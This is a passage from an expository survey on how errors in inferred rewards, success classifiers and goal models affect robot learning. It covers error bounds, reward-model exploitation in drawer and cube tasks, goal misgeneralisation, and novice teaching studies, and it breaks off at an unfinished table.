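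Smaller differences are less reliable. Each rate comes from 75 attempts, and a rival method that feeds the whole clip into the world model reached 54.7 per cent on the puck task, one success fewer. Changing the success tolerance by a few millimetres could easily reverse that order.

The same 10-degree tolerance is much easier to meet when the robot has time to correct itself than when it has a single try. When the robot could stop, look and plan again up to twice, the original model's success rate on the arm task rose from 52.0 to 82.7 per cent, and the improved model's rose from 61.3 to 93.3 per cent.

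### When an intermediate target is close enough

Robots also use thresholds along the way to a distant goal. Ke, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner that replaces the final goal with a nearer one, then with a nearer one still, until the agent can reliably reach it. The planner stops when

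D(s, g) ≤ ε_exec,

where D(s, g) is the estimated cost of getting from the current state s to the proposed target g. This threshold doesn't define success. It determines when a target is close enough to attempt.

The cost is roughly a discounted count of the steps before arrival, and with γ = 0.995 it can't exceed 200. The mazes use a threshold of 100, so if the estimates were exact, the agent would accept any target up to about 140 steps away.

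Ke and colleagues varied this threshold in two large mazes. With a simple moving point, an intermediate value worked best. If the threshold was too high, the agent set off for targets it couldn't reliably reach, and if it was too low, the planner kept choosing nearer targets and the agent made little progress. With a simulated humanoid, a stricter threshold worked better, probably because walking is harder to control and the humanoid needs closer targets. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the agent can move as well as on the maze's layout.

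They also removed the threshold and made the planner choose a fixed number of nearer targets each time. The point's success rate fell from 82 per cent with the threshold to 69, 37 and 17 per cent with one, two and three forced replacements. The humanoid's rate fell from 42 per cent to 9, 2 and 0 per cent.

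## How errors in the inferred goal reach the learned policy

An error in the inferred goal can have almost no effect on a robot's performance, or it can make every attempt fail. The effect depends less on the size of the error than on which states it affects and whether the robot can reach them.

### A small error in every state

Suppose the learner's reward r̂ differs from the user's true reward r by at most δ in every state. The value of a fixed policy π is a discounted sum of rewards, and each step contributes an error of at most δ before discounting, so

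|V^π under r̂ − V^π under r| ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the same sum to turn an error in a learned reward into an error in a policy's value.

The robot follows π̂, the best policy for r̂, while the user would want π*, the best policy for r. Three facts connect them:

1. The value of π* under r is at most δ/(1 − γ) higher than its value under r̂.
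2. Under r̂, π* is no better than π̂.
3. The value of π̂ under r̂ is at most δ/(1 − γ) higher than its value under r.

Together they limit how much the user loses:

V^π* under r − V^π̂ under r ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the user loses at most 2 points. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The loss can be that large. Suppose the robot can spend every step in state A, with a true reward of 0.51, or in state B, with a true reward of 0.49. If the learner underestimates A's reward by 0.01 and overestimates B's by 0.01, it assigns both a reward of 0.50. If the robot then chooses B, it loses 0.02 per step, for a total loss of 2.

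### A large error in one state

Now suppose the slot task has 10,000 states, and the true reward is 1 for every step in which the part is seated. The learned reward is correct in every state except one, where the part rests crookedly on the lip and the learned reward is 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than before. But the bound depends on the largest error, which is now 1, so it limits the loss only to 200. This is uninformative because the robot can't lose more than 100 anyway.

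If the robot can reach the lip in 5 steps and seat the part in 10, the learned reward gives

- 0.99⁵ × 100 = 95.1 for leaving the part on the lip;
- 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.4 for seating it.

The robot leaves the part on the lip every time, and its true reward is 0.

The average error was misleading because it counted all 10,000 states equally, while the trained robot spends nearly all its time in one of them. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more informative bound for tasks of fixed length. In discounted form it is

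loss ≤ Σ_s [ d*(s) − d̂(s) ] × [ r(s) − r̂(s) ],

where d*(s) and d̂(s) are the discounted numbers of visits to s under π* and π̂. In the example, only the lip contributes. The best policy never stays there and the robot's policy makes 95.1 discounted visits, so the bound is (0 − 95.1) × (0 − 1) = 95.1, close to the true loss of 90.4. If the robot could hardly ever reach that state, the error would hardly matter.

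Scores that are too low do less damage than scores that are too high. If r̂ is never higher than r, the robot earns at least as much true reward as r̂ predicts, and the loss in true reward is at most the error in r̂ along the path of the best policy. For example, if the learner wrongly rejects one of 20 acceptable positions for the part, the robot can use another. But wrongly accepting a single position is enough to ruin the policy if the robot can reach that position more easily than an acceptable one.

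#### Why a reward can pass its accuracy test and still mislead

In practice, engineers often penalise the policy for moving far from its starting behaviour, so it doesn't go all the way to the highest-scoring outcome. With the usual penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best new policy changes the frequency of each attempt according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / c),

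where a larger c means a stronger penalty. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 17 per cent of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14 per cent and achieves nothing in 69 per cent. If the scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 and c = 0.6, the new shares are 30, 25 and 45 per cent. Success has nearly doubled, and so has opening the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues observed this with the reward model Robometer, which rejected most failed attempts correctly but often accepted the wrong drawer. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own test of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition:

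| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's test | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training on Robometer had worked.

Training makes an outcome more common when its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Engineers can compare these scores before training. Luo and colleagues did so for a robot that had to stack a particular cube, and predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent. Neither of the other arrangements showed such an increase.

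They also found a fix for the drawer task. Before scoring an attempt, they redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. The fix requires a way to redraw the scene. It would not help with a part that is on the lip instead of in the slot, because the instruction mentions the part and the redrawing would leave it where it is.

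### Errors from estimated dynamics and expert actions

Some errors in an inferred reward arise because the learner usually has to estimate both the dynamics P and the expert's policy π_E from a limited number of observations. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) shows how errors in these estimates affect the feasible reward set.

They first write down every reward under which the expert is optimal:

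r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) 1[π_E(a | s) = 0] + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The nonnegative number ζ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than what the expert does. V can be any function of the state, and the terms containing it are the potential shaping from earlier, with Φ = −V.

Now replace P and π_E with the estimates P̂ and π̂_E, and keep ζ and V the same. This produces a reward r̂ in the estimated feasible set. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error propagation theorem:

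|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) 1[π_E(a | s) = 0] 1[π̂_E(a | s) > 0] + γ | Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) |.

The policy term, which contains ζ, is positive only if the learner's estimate of the expert's policy includes an action the expert never takes. If a faulty log shows the user dropping the part on purpose, the learner has to treat dropping as optimal, and its reward is wrong by the full penalty for dropping. The term is zero once the learner has correctly identified one of the expert's actions in each state.

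*The dynamics term*, which contains P and P̂, is the error in the predicted value of the next state. Suppose a push seats the part 80 per cent of the time, but the learner estimates 70 per cent. If V is 1 when the part is seated and 0 when it isn't, and γ = 0.9, the term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In a long task with rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, V can reach 100, so the same error in the estimate could distort the reward by 9.9.

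Lindner and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tasks of fixed length H. In these tasks, the largest possible ζ and V are proportional to the number of steps left, so mistakes about the early steps can distort the reward most. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to teams of robots. It reduces the estimation error by rotating and reflecting each demonstration to create more data, which works if the task is the same from every direction.

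#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward close to the user's, but the learner may choose a different one. The reverse version guarantees that any reward the learner chooses is close to one that fits the expert's behaviour, but that reward may not be the user's. Better estimates therefore don't resolve the ambiguity among rewards that fit equally well.

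The theorem also assumes that the expert is optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes this assumption for a learner that observes K experts, each of whom may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε_mis. The learner's guarantee then weakens by 2Kε_mis. With two experts and ε_mis = 0.05, this is 0.2, and more recordings do not reduce it.

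Estimating P and π_E takes a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner can try any action in any state and ask the expert what to do there. Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption, so their learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Even when the learner can request observations from any state, their upper bound on the number of observations for the simplest sampling plan grows as H⁵/ε², where H is the length of the task and ε is the error they allow in the result. Halving the allowed error quadruples this bound, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by up to 32.

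When the robot will use the reward in a new environment, Metelli and colleagues add the strong assumption that every reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the old environment also explains what the expert would do in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable because rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can favour different policies in the new environment, as with the better gripper.

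Metelli and colleagues' simplest bound on the policy's loss is also looser than the one derived above. It first bounds the error in Q* using the error in the reward, then bounds the policy's loss using the error in Q*, and each step introduces a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 200, compared with 2 from the direct argument.

### Retraining on accepted attempts

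Many robots learn by imitating their own past attempts, using only the ones that a success classifier accepts. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) warns that when the classifier accepts a failed attempt, it enters the training data as a positive example, with nothing to indicate that it failed.

Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the classifier accepts 95 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. It accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures. So 45 of the 140 accepted attempts, or 32 per cent, are failures, even though the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time.

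The effect of further retraining depends on which failures the classifier accepts. We assume that the retrained policy reproduces the accepted attempts in the same proportions. If each failure has the same 5 per cent chance of acceptance, the next round removes nearly all the remaining failures. If the classifier instead accepts every attempt that leaves the part on the lip and rejects every other failure, attempts of that kind stay in the data in every round. The table gives the true success rate in both cases.

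| Rounds of retraining | Accepts failures at random | Always accepts parts on the lip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 98% | 67% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% |

In the last column, the success rate falls slightly after the first round because the classifier accepts all the parts on the lip but only 95 per cent of the seated ones.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested whether the pattern of mistakes in judging success affects the learned policy, using a simulated arm that stacked cubes or placed them in a tray. They trained one policy on the attempts that a vision-language model accepted. For the other, they shuffled the model's verdicts among the successes and among the failures, which kept the number of mistakes the same but made them random. In the most extreme of eight settings, the final success rate was 75.8 per cent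 with the model's own verdicts and 92.8 per cent with the shuffled ones. Most of the difference came from attempts that left the cube on the table behind the tray, which made up 15.4 per cent of attempts with the model's own verdicts and 1.2 per cent with the shuffled ones. The pattern of mistakes clearly mattered in four of the eight settings, and in the rest the evidence was too weak to tell.

Making the classifier stricter can make the learned policy worse. In one setting, raising the acceptance threshold to 0.995 lowered the final success rate from 91.4 to 72.8 per cent. At that threshold, the classifier would have kept only about a third of the successes in a set of test scenes. Where the first camera's view was the problem, checking accepted attempts from a second camera worked better, raising the success rate in the worst setting from 75.6 to 94.0 per cent.

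#### A better policy has different failures

A classifier's error rate can also change as the policy improves. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues trained only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and used the vision-language model just to monitor the results. The average success rate during training was 97.0 per cent, compared with 66.8 per cent for an untrained policy. Some of the attempts the model wrongly accepted were "hovers", in which the arm holds the cube above the tray floor without letting go. Accepted hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, but the share of hovers that the model accepted rose from 31 to 50 per cent.

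The remaining hovers were lower. When the bottom of the cube is below the rim of the tray, the rim hides the gap underneath it from the front camera. In a separate test, the model accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, already raised the acceptance rate to 41 per cent, so the training method explains part of the change. The controller was a simple script with a few adjustable numbers, and a neural network might behave differently.

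*RoboCoEvo* (2026) found a larger drop with a different kind of detector. In this system, an AI agent writes programs that detect and recover from a robot's failures. The first programs detected at least 94 per cent of the failures they were written for, but only 54 to 72 per cent of the improved policy's failures. Detection returned to its earlier level after the agent revised the programs using the new failures. A success classifier probably also needs updating with examples from each new version of the policy.

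### How much imitating successes can help

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives an exact account of this kind of retraining. If the learner identifies successes correctly and has unlimited data, imitating them never makes the policy worse. For a task with a single decision, the relative improvement is

I = ( standard deviation of q(a) / mean of q(a) )²,

where q(a) is the probability that action a succeeds, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the policy's current choices. In longer tasks the same formula gives the one-step improvement in each state.

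The robot used the two placement methods from the discussion of tolerances equally often. At a tolerance of 5 mm, slow placement succeeded 90 per cent of the time and a quick shove 40 per cent. The mean success rate is 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.25, so I = (0.25/0.65)² = 0.148. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate by a relative 14.8 per cent, from 65 to about 75 per cent.

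If the actions are about equally good, imitating successful attempts changes almost nothing. With two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, it raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, while always choosing the better action would give 50.5. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study of a chess-playing robot, shows how little retraining may achieve even with correct labels. Adding the successes from 1,000 of the robot's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations gave no improvement beyond evaluation noise, and neither did using 10,000 of each.

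#### When the criterion is wrong

If the learner selects attempts by a proxy criterion instead of the user's, the improvement changes by a factor of

√( I_proxy / I ) × correlation,

where the correlation is between how good the actions look under the proxy and how good they really are. A proxy can therefore speed up learning if it separates the actions more sharply, or make the policy worse if the correlation is negative.

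In the placement example, the user needed accuracy within 5 mm, but the learner imitated only attempts within 1 mm. Slow placement met the 1 mm criterion 10 per cent of the time and the shove 15 per cent, so I_proxy = (0.025/0.125)² = 0.04. The two criteria rank the methods in opposite order, so the correlation is −1. The factor in the formula is therefore −√(0.04/0.148) = −0.52, which turns the 14.8 per cent improvement into a 7.7 per cent loss and lowers the true success rate from 65 to 60 per cent.

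By the same formula, random classifier errors do less harm than patterned ones. If the classifier accepts 95 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures whatever the robot did, an action with success probability q passes with probability 0.05 + 0.90q. This is linear in q, so actions keep their order, the correlation is 1, and the errors only slow learning. With an average success rate of 10 per cent, the improvement is 0.90 × 0.10/0.14 = 64 per cent of what correct labels would give. If the classifier instead always accepts parts on the lip, actions that leave them there score well, and the correlation can fall below zero.

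In the paper's example, one of 100 actions reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold mostly selects the reliable action and works better than using the true scores directly. A very high threshold selects the other actions, because they are more likely to score almost 1, and the policy ends up worse than it was at the start.

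### Errors that add up over stages

When a task has several stages, errors can also accumulate from one stage to the next. Suppose the robot assembles five parts and positions each one relative to the one before, with an error of 2 mm each time. If the errors are all in the same direction, the fifth part ends up 10 mm off. This would happen if the learner had inferred a gap that was 2 mm too wide, or if the robot stopped at the same edge of the goal region every time.

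Independent errors partly cancel. If 2 mm is the standard deviation of each error along one axis, the standard deviation after five stages is

√5 × 2 ≈ 4.5 mm.

With normally distributed errors and a tolerance of 5 mm, the first part is acceptable 99 per cent of the time and the fifth 74 per cent. A robot that measured every position from a fixed corner of the workbench would keep the error at 2 mm, so the accuracy of later parts depends on whether the inferred goal defines positions relative to the previous part or to a fixed point.

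Some systems infer a target state and pass it directly to the policy. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the final state of a demonstration from the current state. At test time, a second network chooses actions to reach the predicted state. Their method, Cago, outperformed the other learning methods they tested on several difficult simulated manipulation tasks, with only 10 or 20 demonstrations per task.

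Any error in the prediction becomes an error in where the robot tries to go. The predictor minimises squared error, so its best prediction when several endings are possible is their average. If the user puts half the parts in a left slot and half in a right slot, and the current state doesn't indicate which comes next, the predicted target is halfway between the slots, so even a policy that reaches it exactly misses both.

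### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Errors in a cloned policy can accumulate at every step. Ross and Bagnell proved the classic result that the total cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake it is lost for the remainder of the task. A mistake at step t spoils about T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

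ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … ≈ εT²/2.

If the robot has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step, the expected number of spoiled steps is 5 in a task of 100 steps and 20 in a task of 200. With DAgger, the expert also shows the robot how to recover, so the expected number grows only in proportion to εT, where T is the number of steps in the task. If each mistake spoils only 3 steps, the expected number is 0.3 for the shorter task and 0.6 for the longer one.

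Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a similar advantage without asking the expert for more help. Their method infers a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. At each moment it plans a short distance ahead, compares the plan with the next part of the demonstrations and adjusts the cost to bring them closer together. They prove that if the planned and demonstrated controls differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than ε at every step, then

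difference between the states visited < T √(ε/2).

The difference ranges from 0, when the robot and the expert visit the same states equally often, to 1, when they visit no states in common. With ε = 0.0002, the limit is 0.5 after 50 steps and 1 after 100, where it no longer rules out any difference.

Xu and colleagues present this linear growth as an advantage over cloning, but the two results concern different quantities. The chance that the cloned policy has made a mistake by step T is at most εT, which is also linear. Cloning's quadratic bound comes from adding up the cost of being lost over all the remaining steps, and the same addition would seem to make the new bound quadratic too. Xu and colleagues state that the total cost grows linearly, but this doesn't appear to follow from their theorem.

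Their experiments are better evidence for the method, although they compare it with other ways of inferring a reward or imitating an expert, not with cloning. On the simulated one-legged Hopper, with heavy noise in the controls, the method's policy earned 96 per cent of the expert's reward, compared with 24 per cent for GAIL and 43 per cent for f-IRL, which matches the states the expert visits.

Errors in the learned dynamics may reduce the policy's total reward more than errors in the learned reward do. Duan and colleagues use a bound from earlier work in which a dynamics error α can reduce the total by up to αR_max/(1 − γ)². Here α is the largest difference between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. With α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward R_max of 1, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible total reward. A reward error of 0.01 can reduce the total by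 at most 2, because it affects the score of each state but doesn't make the robot's predictions of later states less accurate.

### Goals that differ only in new settings

All the errors described so far could show up during training. A wrong goal can also produce the right behaviour throughout training and fail only when something changes. If the slot was always at the left end of the bench, "put the part in the slot" and "put the part at the left end" fit every attempt equally well. If somebody then moves the slot, a robot that learned the second goal will still put the part at the left end.

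A learned policy can pursue the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal misgeneralisation* describes a policy that remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

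More training examples help only if some of them distinguish the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies what happens when such examples are rare. If the coin is at the end in 999 of every 1,000 training levels, an agent that always runs to the end collects it 99.9 per cent of the time. Training that stops once the average score is within 1 per cent of the best possible may well produce this agent.

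The paper proposes minimising the largest *regret* instead, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's result. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 0 in 999 levels and 1 in the other, so its largest regret is 1, however rare that level is. A training method that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep returning to that one. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an agent approximately maximises its average reward but not when it approximately minimises its largest regret. In grid-world experiments, training on random levels led to the wrong goal, while methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the best policy.

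However, regret depends on the reward. If the learner has inferred that the user wants parts at the left end of the bench, a robot that takes them there has zero regret under that reward, even in a room where the slot is on the right. Regret-based training can help a policy generalise correctly from a good reward, but it can't show that the reward is wrong.

Xu and colleagues compared two inferred costs that performed equally well until the environment changed. On a simulated two-legged walker without control noise, their method and f-IRL both reached 99 per cent of the expert's reward. They then added heavy noise to the environment and trained new policies on the same inferred costs. Their method reached 69 per cent of the original expert reward, and f-IRL reached 22 per cent. An expert in the noisy environment earned about 72 per cent, so the harder task explains nearly all of their method's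 decline but less than half of f-IRL's.

A policy that takes the target as an input can also fail at particular targets while its average success rate looks acceptable. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained such a policy 20 times on an 8-by-8 grid. Success rates averaged 44 per cent and ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across runs, and each policy was much better at reaching some squares than others.

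Dash proposes checking each target by counting the neighbouring squares from which the policy steps into it. If there are none, the policy can't reach that target from any other square. Flagging every target that the policy enters from at most half of its neighbours found 93 per cent of the targets with low success rates, and 92 per cent of the flagged targets had low success rates. The check misses some failures, because a policy may enter the target from every neighbouring square but get stuck in a loop farther away. Dash's grids were small enough to test every starting square. Testing every starting position would be impossible for a real arm, but an engineer could still start the arm just outside a new slot and see whether it goes in.

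## Robots taught by ordinary users

People who have never taught a robot tend to demonstrate the goal of a task more reliably than the motions needed to reach it. Akgun and Thomaz (2015), in *Simultaneously learning actions and goals from demonstration*, describe novices who guided a robot's arm to close a box and, in a single demonstration, swung its hand at the lid several times before the lid shut. A robot that copied the whole recording would also copy the misses, but the recording is still a good example of the goal because it ends with a closed box.

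Akgun and Thomaz learn two models from the same demonstrations. An *action model* describes how the robot's hand moves relative to the object, and the robot uses it to perform the task. A *goal model* describes how the object looks at each stage, and the robot uses it to check whether an attempt worked.

### Learning the movement and the goal separately

The teacher moves the robot's arm by hand and marks important moments, called keyframes, by saying "go here". At each keyframe, the robot records seven numbers for the position and orientation of its hand relative to the object, and 43 numbers for how the object looks to an overhead camera, including its colour, size, position and surface shape. Teachers can also do the task with their own hands while the robot watches, but this provides data only for the goal model.

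Both models are hidden Markov models, which assume that a task goes through a few steps the robot can't observe directly and that each step produces measurements scattered around an average. For the box, the steps might be an open lid, a half-closed lid and a closed one. Training alternates between estimating which step each keyframe belongs to and adjusting the averages, the scatter and the probabilities of moving from one step to another. Akgun and Thomaz repeat this with different numbers of steps and keep the version that fits best after a penalty for extra steps.

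To perform the task, the robot finds the most probable sequence of steps in the action model and moves its hand smoothly through the average position for each one. To check the result, it takes the camera measurements q₁, …, q_n from the keyframes of its attempt and calculates their likelihood under the goal model:

P(q₁, …, q_n) = Σ π(s₁) P(q₁ | s₁) × [ Π_t T(s_t | s_{t−1}) P(q_t | s_t) ] × ζ(s_n).

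The sum covers every possible sequence of steps s₁, …, s_n, and the product runs from the second keyframe to the last. π is the probability of starting in a step, T the probability of moving from one step to the next, and ζ the probability that a demonstration ends in a step. Without ζ, a half-finished attempt could pass because everything looked right until it stopped. The robot counts the attempt as a success if log P is at least −500.

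This threshold acts as a success tolerance. Suppose the closed box measures 100 mm high in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A lid stuck 20 mm too high lowers the log-likelihood by (20/2)²/2 = 50. If the camera were noisier and the standard deviation were 5 mm, the same lid would lower it by only 8. Whether a result passes therefore depends partly on how much the demonstrations varied, as with the tolerances that Davchev and colleagues calculated from a demonstrator's movements. Akgun and Thomaz chose a threshold of −500 from tests on the demonstrations and used it for every teacher and both skills.

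### Eight novices, two skills

Eight people aged 18 to 26, none of whom had taught a humanoid robot before, each spent about half an hour teaching one to close a box and to pour coffee beans from a cup into a bowl. For each skill, they guided the robot's arm through six demonstrations and gave three more with their own hands, so the goal models had nine examples and the action models had six. The researchers left only the relevant object on the table to simplify the robot's view, and corrected the object's outline by hand where the software had split it into pieces.

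The demonstrations were much more alike in how the object looked than in how the arm moved. A goal model trained on one person's demonstrations accepted about three quarters of those from the other seven people, while the corresponding action models did very poorly. One box model accepted none of the others' demonstrations because its teacher had marked only two or three keyframes per demonstration and the others had marked four to six. These tests included only successful demonstrations, so a goal model that accepted everything would have scored perfectly.

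The trials on the robot are a better test because they include failures. The robot performed each person's version of each skill five times. The researchers counted closing the box as a success only if the box was fully closed, and pouring as a success if most of the beans reached the bowl.

| | Closing the box | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
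| Successes that the goal model accepted | 22 of 23 | 29 of 30 |
| Failures that the goal model accepted | 3 of 17 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

(The paper's printed totals for pouring differ slightly from these, but its rows for the individual teachers add up to the figures here.)

The 90 per cent accuracy looks less impressive for pouring, where a model that accepted every attempt would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Across both skills, the goal models accepted 6 of 27 failures and rejected 2 of 53 successes. Three of the eight people taught the models that accepted those six failures.

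Still, the results support learning the goal separately. One person's action model failed to close the box in all five attempts, and their goal model correctly classified all five as failures. Failures typically came from small movement errors, such as fingers catching on the body of the box and tilting it, or a cup not tipping far enough. A person can easily teach such an error by accident, even when every demonstration ends with a closed box or a full bowl.

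### Practising against a learned goal

If the goal model is good and the action model is bad, the robot can practise by itself. In *Self-Improvement of Learned Action Models with Learned Goal Models*, also from 2015, the same two researchers had it do so in a loop:

1. Draw a random variation of the movement from the action model and perform it.
2. Keep the attempt if the goal model accepts it, and discard it otherwise.
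3. After five attempts, which make up one episode, retrain the action model on the attempts kept so far.

The user's demonstrations stay in the training data until the robot has ten accepted attempts, and then the robot drops them.

One version of the method also changes how widely the robot searches. It multiplies the action model's variance by

λ = 1 + α [ 1 − exp( −(log((1 − r)/r))² / h ) ],

where r is the share of recent attempts that passed. If half of them passed, λ = 1 and the robot keeps its normal variation. With the settings used on the real robot, α = 0.5 and h = 1.75, a pass rate of 10 per cent gives λ ≈ 1.47, so the robot tries movements farther from its current average. A pass rate of 90 per cent has the same effect, because the aim is then to find out how far the movement can vary and still work.

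On the real robot, pouring and closing the box both started with a success rate of 0 per cent. Pouring became successful after three episodes (15 attempts) with the adjusted search and four (20 attempts) without it. Closing the box also improved, and faster with the adjusted search. In simulation, the robot initially closed the box 40 per cent of the time, and every version of the method reached at least 80 per cent within ten episodes.

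The goal models correctly classified 93 per cent of 100 box attempts and 91 per cent of 100 pours. Akgun and Thomaz do not separate accepted failures from rejected successes, so the share of failures accepted could be much higher than the overall error rate. If 80 of the 100 pours had succeeded and all nine errors were accepted failures, the model would have accepted 9 of 20 failures. Accepted failures do the most harm when they are all of one kind, as the earlier retraining calculation showed. The robot learned both skills despite these errors.

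But the researchers, not novices, produced the bad demonstrations. They shifted the recorded hand positions in the box data by 3 centimetres, and they gave ten deliberately poor demonstrations of pouring, with the cup 1 to 2 centimetres away from the bowl and tilted too little. They also taught the goal models themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a novice's goal model can repair the same novice's action model. In the earlier study, all five of one person's pours failed, but that person's goal model accepted two of them. A robot that retrained on those two would have learned only from failures.

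### Showing a task and doing it

The Boltzmann model assumes that a person is only trying to get the job done. A person who is teaching also wants the observer to understand the goal, and may move less efficiently to make it obvious. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this by starting with an observer who assumes ordinary, efficient behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward R from a path. The teacher then favours paths that lead this observer to the right answer:

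P_show(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α,

where a larger α means a more deliberate teacher.

Suppose two equally short routes lead to slot A, and someone who just wants to reach A takes each half the time. Someone who wants slot B mistakenly takes the left route to A 10 per cent of the time and the right route to A 2 per cent of the time. An observer with even priors gives A a probability of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 after seeing the left route and 0.5/0.52 = 0.96 after seeing the right. A teacher with α = 1 takes the right route 54 per cent of the time, and one with α = 10 takes it 81 per cent of the time.

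Ho and colleagues tested the prediction with 59 online participants, who moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group only had to reach the goal. The other group, the teachers, knew that a partner would watch their moves to learn where the goal was, and that they would earn a bonus if the partner got it right. For the two goals where the model predicts a difference, teachers took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the first group, even though every path revealed the goal by ending there. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

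In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, and only the participants knew which. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked over several safe colours on purpose and went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

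A learner that assumes efficient behaviour can misinterpret this kind of teaching. Suppose a user seating a part stops for three steps to turn it towards the camera, so that the robot can see which edge goes under the lip. With β = 1, the three wasted steps make the path e³ ≈ 20 times less likely under the true goal than under a goal in which turning the part is worthwhile, so the robot may wrongly infer that the user values turning the part.

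Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the tile rewards more accurately from teaching than from efficient behaviour. Paths over safe tiles contain information that an efficient path leaves out. But the researchers had also restricted the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. It could infer that a colour was harmless, but not that the teacher enjoyed walking on it. Without this restriction, the teacher's loops could have led it to that mistaken conclusion. Teaching probably helps an ordinary learner most when the learner's designers have ruled out the wrong explanations for the teacher's extra movements.

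### Asking about the highest-scoring outcomes

A user can also correct an inferred goal after the robot has started to learn. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) let the robot show the user a picture during training and ask whether the task is done. The robot uses a success classifier as its reward. It collects thousands of pictures, so it has to choose carefully which ones to ask about.

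The usual approach in machine learning is to ask about the picture the classifier is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well, because avoiding false acceptances matters more than classifying every state accurately. Their robot instead asks about the highest-scoring picture since the last question. If the classifier gives 0.5 to a picture of a part halfway to the slot and 0.97 to one of a part resting on the lip, the robot asks about the second picture.

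The two versions of the method use the answers differently. In the plain version, the picture joins the training data as a success or a failure, so a "no" directly lowers the score of similar pictures. The other version adds questions to VICE, which already treats everything the robot does as a negative example, so a "no" adds nothing new. A "yes" gives the robot another success example, so the user can supply fewer at the start.

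The table shows success rates on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Each task started with 80 pictures of successful outcomes, and each rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Classifier only | VICE only | Classifier with questions | VICE with questions |
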